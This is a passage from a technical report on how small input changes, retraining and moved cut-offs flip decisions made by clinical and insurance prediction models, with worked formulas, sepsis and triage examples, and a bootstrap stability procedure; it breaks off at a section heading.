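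Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, ran a locally trained version of the sepsis model without showing the scores to clinicians. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) found that a cut-off of 9 best balanced sensitivity and specificity there. At that cut-off, the model caught 82% of sepsis cases, and 11% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

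The model's apparent accuracy also depends on the definition of sepsis. Dutta and colleagues compared the same scores with three widely used definitions and obtained AUROCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94. A tester comparing cut-offs between hospitals has to make sure the hospitals use the same definition.

Another cut-off determines whether a patient's score is usable at all. Epic recommends discarding scores from a patient's first hour if no complete blood count is available, because it found that they vary a great deal. Whether a new patient has a usable score can therefore depend on how fast the laboratory works. At Michigan, 30% of the patients with sepsis met the definition within the first hour and without a blood count. Wong and colleagues left these patients out, so the 60% applies only to the other 70%, and the model gave a usable warning in at most about 42% of all sepsis cases. Doctors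 may have recognised sepsis in many of the excluded patients without the model, since they were already very ill when they arrived.

### Scoring the same patient again and again

A model that scores a patient every 15 minutes gives random variation many chances to cause an alert. Suppose a stable patient's score fluctuates a little, so that any single reading has a 5% chance of reaching the cut-off. If the readings are independent, the chance that 20 in a row all stay below it is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The chance of at least one alert in those five hours is then about 64%.

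Real readings are correlated, so the true figure is lower. A patient's age and past diagnoses are the same at every reading, and a blood result stays in the record until the next one replaces it. If the score changed only once an hour, five hours would contain five independent readings and the chance of an alert would be 23%, while if it never changed, the chance would be 5%.

The Michigan figures indicate roughly how strong the correlation is. Wong and colleagues found that about 4% of readings not followed by sepsis within four hours were over the cut-off. If readings were independent, a patient with the median number of readings, 93, would have a 98% chance of going over it at least once. Only 17% of the patients without sepsis ever did. Most of the high readings must therefore come from a minority of patients whose scores stay high for a long time, perhaps because they are seriously ill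 with something else.

A hospital can measure how much repeated readings raise the chance of crossing the cut-off. Among patients who turned out to have no infection, it can compare the share of single readings over the cut-off with the share of patients who crossed it at least once in 24 hours. Some of the crossings, though, will reflect real changes in the patients' condition.

Random variation adds alerts more often than it removes them, because a single high reading is enough to trigger one. If a patient is developing sepsis, the score will often reach the cut-off eventually, and the variation mainly affects when. If each reading has an independent 50% chance of reaching the cut-off, the alert comes on average one reading, or 15 minutes, after the first opportunity. Dutta and colleagues cite research that links each hour of delay in treatment with a 4% increase in deaths. A flip test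 should therefore record the time of the first alert as well as whether there was one.

Researchers often judge a sepsis model by each patient's highest score, which shows whether the model ever flagged the patient but not how many false alerts the staff saw. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) compared this method with an hour-by-hour evaluation for 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston. They used the revised model without local tuning and a cut-off of 25. The AUROC was 0.86 by highest score, with six false alerts for every true one. When they judged the model hour by hour on whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

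Other studies found a smaller drop. Wong and colleagues obtained AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.86 for individual readings, and Dutta and colleagues 0.84. Local tuning may explain part of the gap. Another likely reason is that Tuttle and colleagues calculated the AUROC separately for each hour of the stay and then averaged them. Most sepsis began within 12 hours of admission, and their method does not reward the model for scoring new arrivals higher than patients who have been in hospital for days.

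Many hospitals mute further alerts for some hours after the first to reduce the burden on staff, so one chance crossing of the cut-off can affect later decisions. In the Boston data, 13.6% of the scores in the first two hours reached 25, compared with 1.7% to 2.9% later on. A patient whose score briefly reaches 25 on arrival could develop sepsis six hours later without setting off a second alert. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours, the AUROC fell to 0.53, hardly better than guessing. That probably overstates the harm, because the staff did get the first alert and may have continued to monitor the patient. Hospitals could also reduce repeat alerts by setting separate cut-offs for starting and ending an alert.

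### Five levels of urgency

The Emergency Severity Index sorts emergency patients from level 1, the most urgent, to level 5. The Emergency Nurses Association, a US professional body, has owned it since 2019, and according to the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* the algorithm is fundamentally the same as in earlier editions. Teaching material from TTUHSC, a health sciences university in Texas, sets out four questions that the nurse asks in order:

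1. Is the patient dying? If so, the patient is level 1.
2. Is this a patient who should not wait? If so, level 2.
3. How many kinds of resource, such as laboratory tests or X-rays, will the patient need? None means level 5, one means level 4, and two or more point to level 3.
4. Are the vital signs of a patient heading for level 3 in the danger zone? If so, the nurse considers level 2.

*Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) explains that levels 1 and 2 depend on how ill the patient is, while levels 3 to 5 depend on how many resources the nurse expects the patient to need. A patient can therefore move from level 4 to level 3 without being sicker. *Emergency Severity Index, Version 4* (Gilboy, Tanabe and colleagues, 2005) counts several blood tests as one resource, but a blood count and a chest X-ray as two. It also treats pain that the patient rates at 7 or more out of 10 as severe, which can justify level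 2. For anyone over eight years old, the danger zone for vital signs is a heart rate above 100, a breathing rate above 20 or an oxygen saturation below 92%, according to the 2012 handbook as quoted in Tom Wade MD's *Pediatric Patients with Emergency Severity Index Level 2*.

Suppose Mr Dahl, who is recovering from his broken hip in a nursing home, develops a cough and goes to the emergency department. If the nurse expects him to need only blood tests, he is level 4. If she also expects a chest X-ray, he is level 3. A pulse of 102 instead of 98 would then be a reason to consider level 2, although anyone's pulse can change by that much within a minute. The nurse may decide that he is only out of breath from climbing onto the trolley, but software that treats 100 as a strict limit would still move him to level 2.

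Trained nurses agree on these levels fairly well, at least when they rate written cases. In *Nurses’ accuracy and self-perceived ability using the Emergency Severity Index triage tool*, 69 nurses at four Swiss hospitals assigned levels to 30 written cases. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Written cases give every nurse the same facts, but at the bedside one nurse may notice something that another misses. *Accuracy of the Emergency Department Triage System using the Emergency Severity Index* cites an early study of real patients in Boston, in which nurses and a researcher chose the same level for 77% of patients and levels one apart for another 22%.

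Agreement can be much lower. *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* (2026) compared the levels that nurses and a physician gave to 1,505 children. The levels matched for 53% of the children, differed by one for 45%, and differed by two or more for 2%. Most of the disagreements concerned levels 3, 4 and 5, which depend on the number of resources a patient is expected to need. Agreement also does not guarantee that the level is right. Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, examined 5.3 million visits to 21 US hospitals and estimated that about a third of the patients had the wrong level. The sensitivity for critically ill patients was 66%.

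Triage models are usually trained to reproduce the level a nurse assigned, though another nurse might have assigned a different one. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Performance and safety of a fine-tuned small language model*, used 74,170 visits to a children's emergency department in Korea, where nurses apply a similar five-level scale, and set aside 14,832 of them for testing. A model built from many decision trees, using only structured data such as age and vital signs, matched the nurse's level for 69.4% of the children, was one level off for 25.9% and was further off for 4.7%. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Emergency Department Triage* (2026) reported nearly the same results for 133,198 patients of all ages, with 67.4% matched exactly and 94.7% within one level.

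Being within one level for 95% of patients is a very weak standard. Lee and colleagues calculated that putting every child in level 3 would achieve 93%. Level 3 is the most common level, and only children in levels 1 and 5 are more than one level away from it.

An error of one level can also matter a great deal. At the hospital in *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage*, patients in level 3 typically waited about 32 minutes in 2024, and patients in levels 4 and 5 about 240 minutes. A patient moved from level 3 to level 4 would typically wait nearly three and a half hours longer. In the Korean test, the decision-tree model moved 1,542 of the 8,348 children in levels 1 to 3, almost one in five, to levels 4 or 5. Lee and colleagues also trained a language model with heavier penalties for under-triage. It moved 1,128 of these children down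 but moved 2,415 less urgent children up, compared with 1,233 for the decision trees.

These count as errors rather than flips, because nobody changed a child's record slightly and reran the model. But errors between neighbouring levels would be expected if many children lie close to a boundary, where a small change could alter their level. Even with an unchanged record, a triage tool in *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) put one written case in level 3 in 17 of 20 runs and in level 2 in the other three.

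The number of patients near a boundary also depends on how the software chooses a level. It might calculate one urgency score and divide the scale with four cut-offs. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a trivial change can shift a score by 0.01 in either direction, about 2% of patients are close enough to any one cut-off to cross it, or about 8% across all four. In this design, a small change moves a patient by only one level unless two cut-offs are very close together.

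Other software calculates a separate probability for each level and picks the highest. A child with vague symptoms might get 0.36 for level 2, 0.29 for level 3 and 0.35 for level 4. If a small change lowers the first number by 0.01 and raises the last by 0.01, the child drops straight from level 2 to level 4. A tester should therefore ask for all five probabilities as well as the final level. The decision is fragile when the two highest probabilities are close, and the fragility is worse if those two levels are not neighbours.

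### Places filled from the top of a list

Gilboy and colleagues describe a high-risk patient as one "you would put in your last open bed". Some services constantly have to choose who gets their last place, and they often do it by ranking patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a programme that gave patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. A commercial algorithm scored all the patients at a large academic hospital. Those above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for enrolment. For those above the 55th, the patient's own doctor received the algorithm's result and considered whether the programme would help. The study's main finding was a bias rather than brittleness. The algorithm predicted the cost of care instead of illness, so it underestimated the needs of Black patients.

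If a flip moves a patient from just above the 97th percentile to just below it, a doctor still considers enrolment. A patient who drops below the 55th percentile loses that review, possibly without anyone noticing.

When patients are ranked for a limited number of places, a change in one patient's score can flip the decision for another, which cannot happen with a fixed cut-off score. Suppose a health system ranks 1,000 patients for 30 places. Mr Dahl is 30th with a score of 0.620, and Mrs Berg is 31st with 0.618. A clerk accidentally enters one of her diagnoses twice, and her score rises to 0.624. She takes the last place from Mr Dahl, although his record and score have not changed. Both decisions are flips. If her score had risen because she had become more ill, giving her the place might have been right, and Mr Dahl's loss would not count as a flip.

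Dividing every score by 100 would put all the ADNEX patients below their cut-off but would leave a ranking unchanged. However, a patient's rank depends on who else is on the list. If the programme accepts the top 3% and the health system takes over a clinic with 500 patients, the number of places grows from 30 to 45. If the newcomers score higher and take 30 of the 45 places, half of the original 30 patients lose theirs. Whether that is fair depends on whether the newcomers really are sicker or only have more diagnoses on file.

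A tester who changes one record at a time and checks only that patient's decision will miss everyone the change displaces. The whole list has to be ranked again after each change, and the flip rate needs a clear denominator. If a retrained model gives four of the 30 places to different people, four patients gain a place and four lose one. The decision has then flipped for 0.8% of the 1,000 patients, while 13% of the places have gone to someone new. A vendor would probably prefer to report the first figure, but the second is more informative for the patients who had a place.

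Ties can also flip decisions for reasons unrelated to the model. If the software rounds scores to whole numbers, a dozen patients may share the score at the boundary when only three places are left. The choice between them may then depend on the record number or the order in which the database happens to return the names. Asking how the software breaks ties takes a minute and can reveal these flips.

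A wrong decision often harms someone other than the patient being assessed. *Development and internal validation of triage-stage prediction models for short-term critical outcomes* (2026) notes that under-triage may delay the recognition of patients who need closer monitoring, while over-triage may add to crowding and use up scarce resources. When the number of places is fixed, the two errors occur together, because giving a place to the wrong patient denies it to another.

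| Kind of cut-off | What moves a case across | Harm if the case is wrongly below | Harm if the case is wrongly above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed score, such as a sepsis alert | A new reading, a late blood result, a refitted model or a moved cut-off | The patient, whose treatment starts late | The patient, through needless tests or drugs, and others whose alerts tired staff ignore |
| Boundaries between urgency levels | A pulse of 102 instead of 98, a pain rating of 7 instead of 6, or one more expected test | The patient, who may wait hours longer | Other patients, who wait behind someone less urgent |
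| Fixed number of places | Any change in the patient's own score, a change in someone else's, new people on the list or a tie | The patient, who loses the place | The patient who should have had the place |

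## Calculating how many decisions can flip and what a flip costs

Small changes can flip only cases close to a cut-off, so the number of flips depends on how many cases are close and how far their scores move. A tester can estimate the flip rate by measuring both. The harm from flips needs a separate calculation and depends mostly on how the cut-off was chosen.

### From one request to all of them

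Suppose an insurer's classifier would give a request the score s without irrelevant disturbances, and the cut-off is t. Each time the software scores the request, rounding, wording and other trivia add an error. The simplest assumption is that these errors are normally distributed around zero with standard deviation σ, the score noise. The decision changes if the error moves the score across the cut-off. *ScoreShield* (2026), which studies noise deliberately added to similarity scores to protect privacy, gives the exact probability of this as Q(|s − t|/σ), where Q(u) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds u. If that probability is q and the request is scored twice with independent errors, the two decisions disagree with probability 2q(1 − q), because they differ only when exactly one score crosses the cut-off.

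With σ = 0.03 the chances are these:

| Distance from the cut-off | One reading lands on the other side | Two readings disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 37% | 47% |
| 0.03 | 16% | 27% |
| 0.06 | 2.3% | 4.4% |
| 0.09 | 0.1% | 0.3% |

Adding up the chances over all requests gives the total. Let f be the density of scores at the cut-off, meaning the share of requests per unit of score. With f = 2, every 0.01 of the scale holds 2% of the requests. If σ is small and f stays roughly the same for a few σ on either side, the share of decisions that differ from the noise-free one is

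f × 2σ × ∫₀^∞ Q(u) du = f × 2σ × 0.399 ≈ 0.80·σ·f

A normally distributed error has an average size of 0.80σ, ignoring its direction, so the formula is the density times the average error size. When two readings each have their own error, the difference between them has a standard deviation of √2 × σ and an average size of 1.13σ, so they fall on opposite sides of the cut-off for about 1.13·σ·f of the requests.

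Kim (2026), in *Lottery Tickets Are Not Deployment Tickets*, proved a version that does not assume a bell curve: for small movements, the share of changed decisions is the density of scores at the cut-off times their average movement there. The proof requires the movements to stay within a fixed limit. Normal errors strictly have no such limit, but the sum above covers them.

### Ten thousand requests

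If an insurer receives 10,000 requests, with f = 2 and σ = 0.03, about 0.80 × 0.03 × 2 = 4.8% of the decisions, or 480, differ from the noise-free ones. Two independent readings of the same requests disagree on about 680. Nobody can observe a noise-free score, so the tester has to divide the 680 by 1.41 to get the 480. About four fifths of the 480 come from the 1,200 requests within 0.03 of the cut-off.

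Both inputs are easy to estimate. If 800 of the 10,000 requests score within 0.02 of the cut-off on either side, f is 0.08 divided by 0.04, or 2. To estimate σ, the tester takes a sample of requests near the cut-off, scores several versions of each that ought to be equivalent, and calculates the standard deviation of each request's scores.

Published values of σ are scarce. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) mentions informal tests of commercial systems in which equivalent inputs typically varied by 2 to 5 percentile points, but notes that this estimate lacks peer-reviewed validation. Each percentile holds 1% of the cases, so f is 1. If the 2 to 5 points are standard deviations, between 1.6% and 4% of decisions would differ from the noise-free ones. The insurer's σ corresponds to 6 percentile points, which is above the 2-to-5-point range.

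The assumption about f need not hold exactly. Suppose f falls steadily from 2.6 at 0.03 below the cut-off to 1.4 at 0.03 above it. The total stays at about 480, but about 285 requests now cross upwards and 195 downwards, so noise alone produces 90 additional approvals. A cluster of identical scores makes the estimate less accurate. If a points-based system gives 300 requests a score exactly at the cut-off, the slightest noise pushes half of them below it, and the formula does not count those flips.

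Kim also gives an upper limit that holds for any distribution of errors. The flip rate cannot exceed the share of cases within a given distance of the cut-off plus the share whose scores move further than that distance. At a distance of 0.06, the insurer's limit is 24% plus 5%, or 29%. This is six times the estimate because it allows for every request near the cut-off moving across it.

### Why AUROC hardly changes

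Suppose half of the insurer's requests deserve approval. The scores in each half follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.15, the two averages are 0.22 apart, and the cut-off is midway between them. The density of scores at the cut-off is about 2, as before. The AUROC is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below 0.22/(√2 × 0.15), or 0.850. Noise with σ = 0.03 increases each curve's standard deviation only to √(0.15² + 0.03²) = 0.153, and the AUROC drops to 0.845.

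Noise reverses the order of about 3.7% of pairs of a deserving and an undeserving request. But pairs with nearly equal scores were already ordered almost at random, so 2.1% of all pairs go from the right order to the wrong one and 1.6% go the other way. Accuracy also changes little, falling from 76.8% to 76.4%, because about 260 of the roughly 480 flips turn a right decision into a wrong one and about 220 do the reverse. Validators would probably attribute a change of that size to chance. *RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a set of pre-deployment tests for clinical software, also reports failures that the AUROC does not reveal.

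Kim measured a similar effect in image classifiers. Each original model sent the 10% of images it was least confident about to a human reviewer. Kim then replaced it with a smaller version and kept the same cut-off. In one comparison, the smaller versions had 80% fewer connections. Average accuracy fell only from 94.5% to 94.4%, but 8.5% of the accept-or-review decisions changed. That is nearly half the 18% expected if two models each picked 10% of the images at random. If both models still review 10%, more than 40% of the images in the review queue are different. Across the comparisons with small differences in accuracy, roughly 7% to 10% of decisions changed. The images showed everyday objects, not patients, so the rate for a clinical model could be higher or lower.

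### What makes scores noisy

Score noise is roughly the size of the trivial change in the input times the model's steepness, which is how much the score moves per unit of input. Mrs Berg's score fell from 0.104 to 0.098 when her tumour measured 60 mm instead of 62 mm, a steepness of 0.003 per millimetre. If repeated measurements of the same tumour have a standard deviation of 3 mm, they contribute 0.009 to her score noise. With a model three times as steep, they would contribute 0.027.

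A limit on steepness also guarantees that measurement error cannot flip some patients' decisions. If the score never moves by more than 0.003 per millimetre and no measurement is wrong by more than 5 mm, the error cannot flip the decision for anyone whose score is more than 0.015 from the cut-off. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) gives the equivalent rule for image classifiers with several categories. It also notes that the guarantee needs a single limit on the size of the change, and that different kinds of change generally do not share one. For example, a limit in millimetres does not apply to rewording in a clinical note.

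A decision tree's score changes in jumps. A tree might assign a score of 0.12 to tumours of at least 60 mm and 0.07 to smaller ones. A change from 59 mm to 60 mm then raises the score by 0.05, while a change from 61 mm to 90 mm has no effect. Averaging hundreds of trees makes the jumps smaller, unless many of the trees split at the same value.

Rounding can do the same, whether a laboratory rounds a test result to a whole number or the software rounds the score. If the software rounds scores to whole percentages before comparing them with 0.10, it refers everybody who scores 0.095 or more. With f = 2, that changes 1% of the decisions, all from no referral to referral.

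Companies also round a model's weights to make it cheaper to run. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) examined this in models that read a text once and choose from a fixed set of options. The flip rate was typically 0.92 times the average movement of the probabilities, with a range of 0.81 to 1.08. With two options, this ratio serves as f in the formula. Deleting whole layers gave a ratio of only 0.07, because the probabilities changed a lot but the most probable option usually stayed the same. The same changes would flip more decisions at a low cut-off. If all the scores move towards 0.5, a patient's score can rise from 0.08 to above a cut-off of 0.10.

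Default values for missing data move scores less often but further. If Mrs Berg's CA125 result has not arrived, the software may fill in a typical level, which may change her score a great deal. Suppose this happens to 2% of requests and moves each score by 0.20. The standard deviation over all requests is then 0.028, and the bell-curve formula predicts about 450 flips in 10,000. But the average movement is only 0.004, and multiplying it by the density f gives 80 flips, if f is still about 2 that far from the cut-off. When errors come as a few large jumps, the tester should use the average movement instead of σ.

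The variances of independent noise sources add. Three sources with standard deviations of 0.02, 0.02 and 0.01 give a total σ of √(0.0004 + 0.0004 + 0.0001), or 0.03. Removing the smallest source lowers σ only to 0.028, while removing one of the larger ones lowers it to 0.022, so it makes sense to find the largest source before fixing any.

### Deriving a cut-off from benefits and harms

Whether these flips matter depends on what the cut-off represents. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set out the standard derivation, which they credit to Pauker and Kassirer. Acting on a patient who has the condition brings a benefit B compared with not acting, and acting on a patient who does not have it brings a harm H. If a patient has the condition with probability p, acting brings an average benefit of p × B and an average harm of (1 − p) × H. The two are equal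 when p = H/(B + H), so the best policy is to act only above that value.

If missing a cancer is nine times as bad as an unnecessary extensive operation, B is 9, H is 1 and the cut-off is 0.10, as it was for ADNEX. The ratio of harms can also be calculated from the cut-off. An insurer that automatically approves requests with at least a 75% chance of being suitable is in effect treating a wrong approval as three times as bad as a needless review. At 95% the ratio is 19, so anyone who moves a cut-off in the way EviCore's former employees described also changes the ratio, even if unintentionally.

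Doctors often have a third option, which is to order another test. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) therefore derived two cut-offs, one for starting to test and a higher one for treating without a test.

The formula assumes that the probability and the harms are separate quantities. Djulbegovic and colleagues point out that the assumption fails when the model predicts an event that the treatment is meant to prevent, such as a second blood clot, because the calculation counts the clot twice. In that case the cut-off is the harm of the treatment divided by the share of events it prevents. A drug that prevents 80% of clots but causes an equally serious bleed in 2% of patients is worth giving when the clot risk is above 2.5% (0.02/0.8).

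Decision curve analysis uses the same ratio of harms to judge a whole model. If TP is the number of true alarms, FP the number of false ones and n the number of patients, *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the formula

net benefit = TP/n − FP/n × t/(1 − t)

At a cut-off of 0.10, each false alarm cancels one ninth of a true alarm. ADNEX raised 414 true and 164 false alarms among 894 women, so its net benefit was 0.463 − 0.020, or 0.443. Extensive surgery for all 894 would have had a net benefit of 0.485 − 0.057, or 0.428. Using the model instead of operating on everyone was equivalent to correctly treating about 1.4 more cancers per 100 women. A decision curve repeats this calculation over a range of cut-offs.

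Treating everyone can also be worse than treating no one. *Developing a practical machine learning model to predict post implantation syndrome* uses a cut-off of 0.20 to predict a complication of aneurysm repair. The model's net benefit was 6.7 per 100 patients in one test group and 5.9 in a later one, whereas treating everyone had a net benefit of −4.0.

Net benefit, like accuracy, is an average, so it doesn't show whether two models make the same decisions about individual patients. The two invented models have the same net benefit even though they disagreed about four of the clinic's eight patients.

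### The case that flips near the cut-off are cheap

The formula for the cut-off leads to a serious argument that most flips do not matter. Acting on a patient with probability p gains p × B − (1 − p) × H. If the cut-off is H/(B + H), this equals (B + H) × (p − cut-off). A flip puts the patient on the wrong side and therefore costs

(B + H) × |p − cut-off|

which is zero at the cut-off and small near it. Count an unnecessary extensive operation as one unit of harm. If Mrs Berg's probability of cancer really is 0.104, losing her referral costs 10 × 0.004, or 0.04 units. Of 1,000 women like her, 104 have cancer and lose 9 units each, which makes 936. The other 896 avoid a needless operation and gain 1 unit each. The difference is 40 units, or 0.04 per woman.

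Noise also causes most flips near the cut-off, where each flip costs least. Averaged over a whole population, the cost of noise per case is (B + H) × f × σ²/2. If the 10,000 cases with f = 2 and σ = 0.03 were women with ovarian tumours, the 480 flips would together cost 90 units, as much as missing ten cancers. Halving σ would halve the number of flips and cut their total cost to a quarter.

Research on unstable models partly supports this argument. *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness* reports that in a large dataset, refitting the model rarely changed a classification except for people very close to the cut-off of 0.10. *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods* argues that a model can benefit a population even if its individual predictions are unstable. Some evidence on outcomes also supports the argument. *Impact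 of early antiretroviral therapy eligibility on HIV acquisition* describes a study of men whose blood test for prostate cancer was close to 4.0 ng/ml, the level above which they were investigated further. The further investigation did not lower deaths from prostate cancer or from all causes, so a flip there probably led to few extra deaths.

The argument applies only when the patient's real risk is close to the cut-off, and a score close to the cut-off does not guarantee that. *A decomposition of Fisher’s information to inform sample size* compares two patients, one with plausible risks from 0.3 to 0.95 and the other with plausible risks from 0.05 to 0.3. With a cut-off of 0.10, the first patient should get treatment wherever their real risk falls in that range. For the second, the loss from a wrong decision could be anything up to (B + H) × 0.2.

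### Where the argument breaks down

If a model is miscalibrated, the cut-off is in the wrong place. ADNEX's scores ran too low, so the least harmful cut-off was 0.06 instead of 0.10. Suppose that women who score 0.10 really have a risk of 0.16. A woman whose score falls just below the cut-off then loses 10 × (0.16 − 0.10), or 0.6 units, which is 15 times as much as in the calculation for Mrs Berg. A woman whose score rises just above it gains the same amount, so if equal numbers move in both directions, the average hardly changes, even though chance is now deciding cases that have a clear right answer.

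The same thing happens when a budget or a shortage sets the cut-off. Mr Dahl, with a score of 0.620, lost the last place in a care programme to Mrs Berg, whose score should have been 0.618. If the scores are probabilities, B + H is again 10, and the benefits and harms would justify a place for anyone above 0.20, Mr Dahl loses 10 × (0.620 − 0.20), or 4.2 units. The programme as a whole loses 10 × (0.620 − 0.618), or 0.02 units, so an administrator who looks only at the total would see almost no harm.

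The best evidence on the consequences of such a flip comes from a blood test rather than a classifier. Until August 2011, patients with HIV in South Africa generally qualified for antiretroviral drugs once their CD4 count, a measure of the immune system, was below 200. As *The effect of eligibility for antiretroviral therapy on body mass index* explains, a patient with a count of 199 was offered treatment and one with 201 was told to come back in six months. *Regression Discontinuity for Causal Effect Estimation in Epidemiology* lists exercise, smoking and random measurement error among the things that shift the count, so chance largely decided which patients close to 200 qualified.

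That makes the rule a natural experiment, so researchers can compare patients on either side of it using a method called regression discontinuity. Bor, Moscoe and colleagues (2014), in *Regression Discontinuity Designs in Epidemiology*, found that patients just below 200 died at a rate 35% lower than patients just above. Bor and Bärnighausen (2015), in *High Stakes Testing*, followed 4,391 patients and estimated a difference in three-year survival of 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 9.0). The rule decided treatment for only about a third of the patients, because doctors could also treat people based on symptoms. In that third, an estimated 100% of those who qualified were alive after three years, compared with 85% of those who did not.

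A cut-off set where benefit equals harm should not produce such a gap. Early guidelines set it low partly because the first drugs had harmful side effects and clinics needed to treat the sickest patients first. The World Health Organization later raised the recommended cut-off to 350 and then to 500. The delay also did more harm than six months without drugs would suggest. Among patients for whom the rule was decisive, Bor and Bärnighausen estimate that being turned away lowered the share still in care after 18 months from 100% to 63%. An estimate of B that ignored patients who drop out of care would have been far too low, and so could one that ignored patients who never appeal an insurer's denial.

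The size of the effect is uncertain. Oldenburg, Seage and colleagues (2018), in *Antiretroviral Therapy and Mortality in Rural South Africa*, analysed 4,435 patients from the same area and estimated a 34% lower death rate for those who qualified, but the interval ran from 65% lower to 26% higher. For patients who started treatment because of the rule, the estimate was 44% lower and the interval excluded zero. Together with the prostate study, these results suggest that nobody can assume a flip does little harm without looking at the particular cut-off. A hospital or payer that records outcomes can make the same comparison, and a jump in outcomes at the cut-off would show that flips there are harmful.

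The remaining objection is that two patients with the same need have a claim to the same treatment, whatever the average outcome across the population. This would hold even if the cut-off were perfect. Any cut-off separates people who are nearly alike, such as those with counts of 199 and 201. But a consistent rule gives the same record the same answer, and the insurer can tell the patient what made the difference, which it can't meaningfully do if the difference was due to noise.

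Random errors in an insurer's decisions do not give borderline patients an equal chance of approval, because some patients can submit a request more than once. A request exactly at the cut-off has a 50% chance of automatic approval. If the doctor's office rewords the note and resubmits it, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one approval rises to 75%, or 88% with a third attempt. Patients whose doctors have staff for paperwork would get more approvals with the same medical need.

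### How many decisions a moved cut-off changes

Moving the cut-off changes every affected decision in the same direction, whereas noise moves cases in both directions, so gains and losses partly cancel. Bellibatlu and colleagues define the threshold-shift flip rate as the share of cases whose decision changes when the cut-off moves from a reference value to another value. The tester only has to count the scores between the two cut-offs, without running the model again.

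For a small shift, the flip rate is about f times the size of the shift. With f = 2, moving the cut-off by 0.01 changes 2% of decisions, or 200 in 10,000. Noise with σ = 0.03 changes as many decisions as a shift of 0.024. Raising the cut-off by 0.01 has the same effect as lowering every score by 0.01, as a new laboratory method might do. If women who score 0.10 really have a risk of 0.16, and the cut-off rises from 0.10 to 0.11, each of the 200 women whose decisions change loses at least 0.6 units. The total loss is at least 120 units, equivalent to more than 13 missed cancers, and no woman gains anything to offset it.

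The shift being tested has to be realistic. By default, Bellibatlu and colleagues try 17 cut-offs from 0.10 to 0.90 and fail a model if any of them changes more than 10% of decisions. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, moving the cut-off from 0.50 to 0.10 changes 40% of decisions, but nobody makes such a large move by accident. A model can therefore fail because its scores are well spread out, which is often a good quality. Their other criterion is more useful for judging brittleness, since it allows at most 15% of cases within 0.05 of the cut-off. The insurer with f = 2 has about 20% of its cases in that range and would fail. Both limits are starting values that the framework's users should adjust. A payer would learn the most from testing the largest shift it has actually made.

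## Testing whether retraining the model changes the decision

When a vendor retrains a classifier, every patient's score moves a little, even if the patients have not changed. This movement is one source of the score noise σ in the formulas above. A developer can measure it by retraining the model many times and counting how often each patient's decision changes. The test requires the training data and the code, so a hospital or payer that bought its model will usually have to ask the vendor to run it.

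### The bootstrap procedure

Richard Riley and Gary Collins set out a procedure for this in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*. It uses the bootstrap, which imitates recruiting a new group of patients by drawing at random from the existing group. For a model developed on n patients, the steps are:

1. Score all n patients with the original model.
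2. Draw n patients at random from the same n, putting each one back before the next draw. Some patients appear several times in the new sample, and about 37% do not appear at all.
3. Build a new model on this sample, repeating every step that led to the original one.
4. Score the original n patients with the new model and store the scores.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are at least 200 new models.
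6. Compare each patient's stored scores with the original score.

Each new sample has to be as large as the original, because smaller samples produce less stable models and would exaggerate the instability. Every modelling step should also be repeated, because any of them could have turned out differently. If the developers used the data to pick six predictors out of 27, another group of patients might have led them to a different six. A test that keeps the same six and recalculates only their weights would miss this and make the model look more stable than it is. The same applies to filling in missing values and tuning the model's settings. Riley and Collins accept compromises for steps that are hard to automate.

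Two plots display the results. The prediction instability plot has a patient's original score on the horizontal axis and the scores from all the refitted models on the vertical axis, so each patient appears as a column of at least 200 dots. Short columns mean the model is stable. Riley and Collins add lines enclosing the middle 95% of the dots, but they avoid calling this range a confidence interval because that would suggest the patient's true risk probably lies inside it.

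The classification instability plot shows, for each patient, the share of refitted models that put the patient on the other side of the cut-off from the original model. Ideally, this share is close to zero for nearly all patients and rises only in a narrow peak at the cut-off. If it is well above zero far from the cut-off, refitting can flip decisions that looked secure.

*Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness* applies the procedure to GUSTO-I, a trial of clot-dissolving treatments for heart attacks. Of its 40,830 patients, 2,851 (7%) died within 30 days. The researchers built one model on all the patients and another on a random 500, of whom 35 died. The small model had a slightly higher AUROC than the large one (0.82 versus 0.80), but its scores varied much more when it was refitted. For a patient with an original score of 0.20, refitted versions of the large model gave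 scores from 0.15 to 0.25, while those of the small model gave scores from about 0 to 0.8. Some patients whom the small model scored at 0.20 had a 15% to 20% chance of falling below a cut-off of 0.10 in a refitted version.

Averaging the gaps between refitted and original scores gives a single number for the whole model, which was 0.003 for the large model and 0.023 for the small one. Riley and Collins call it the mean absolute prediction error (MAPE), although it measures disagreement with the original model, not with the patient's true risk. A tester can also average the gaps only for patients near the cut-off and multiply the result by the density of scores f to estimate the share of decisions a refit changes. With f = 2 and an average gap of 0.02, the estimate is 4% of decisions. The average gap can also differ between groups of patients. In one of Riley and Collins's models, it was 0.027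 for women and 0.017 for men, partly because the women had higher predicted risks, which tend to vary more.

The bootstrap can only reuse the patients the developers have. If the original sample was small or unrepresentative, every new sample will have the same gaps, and the test may underestimate the instability. The test also cannot show how the model would behave at a hospital with different patients.

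### The empirical decision flip rate

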